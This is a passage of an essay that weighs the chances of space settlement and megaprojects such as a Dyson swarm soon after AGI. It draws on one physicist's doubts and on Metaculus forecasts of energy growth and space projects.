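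The other person in the exchange, an unnamed astrophysicist, thought settlement was the only long-term protection against almost all threats to human survival, and argued that anything the laws of nature allow will happen eventually. Murphy answered that people could hold up a castle in the sky with rockets, but nobody expects them to. He is right that being possible doesn't make something likely. Even if the astrophysicist's argument were true, it wouldn't support Altman, since "eventually" could mean billions of years.

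Murphy's test works well for a settlement that has to survive without supply. It is less useful for an outpost, which can rely on deliveries as Antarctic research stations have done for decades, or for a mining robot, which doesn't need air or food. There may also be no colony on Everest only because nobody has a reason to build one. Murphy's figure of 0.1% is an impression, and how quickly a very large AI workforce could do the remaining 99.9% is still an open question.

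Forecasters have been almost as doubtful about the most ambitious projects. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 46 people had answered *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) by November 2025, and they put the probability at 0.3%. On a related question, forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that another spacecraft would overtake Voyager 1, the most distant one so far, within five years of AGI. To overtake it in five years, a craft would have to travel about ten times as fast, while a near-light-speed craft of the kind Cotra discusses would pass it in about a day.

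The same site's forecasters did expect the physical economy to grow. Their median estimate for the world's energy use five years after AGI was 422,000 TWh a year, more than double today's. That is close to Binder's estimate that the first doubling would take a little over four years, so the forecasters seem to expect fast early growth on Earth but very little time left for megaprojects in space.

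These forecasts come from small groups of volunteers, and they predate the mathematical results that made many people expect faster progress. People are also bad at distinguishing a 0.3% chance from a 3% chance. But even at ten times the Metaculus figure, a Dyson swarm within five years of AGI would be unlikely. A swarm would be a far larger project than the first small factory on the Moon.
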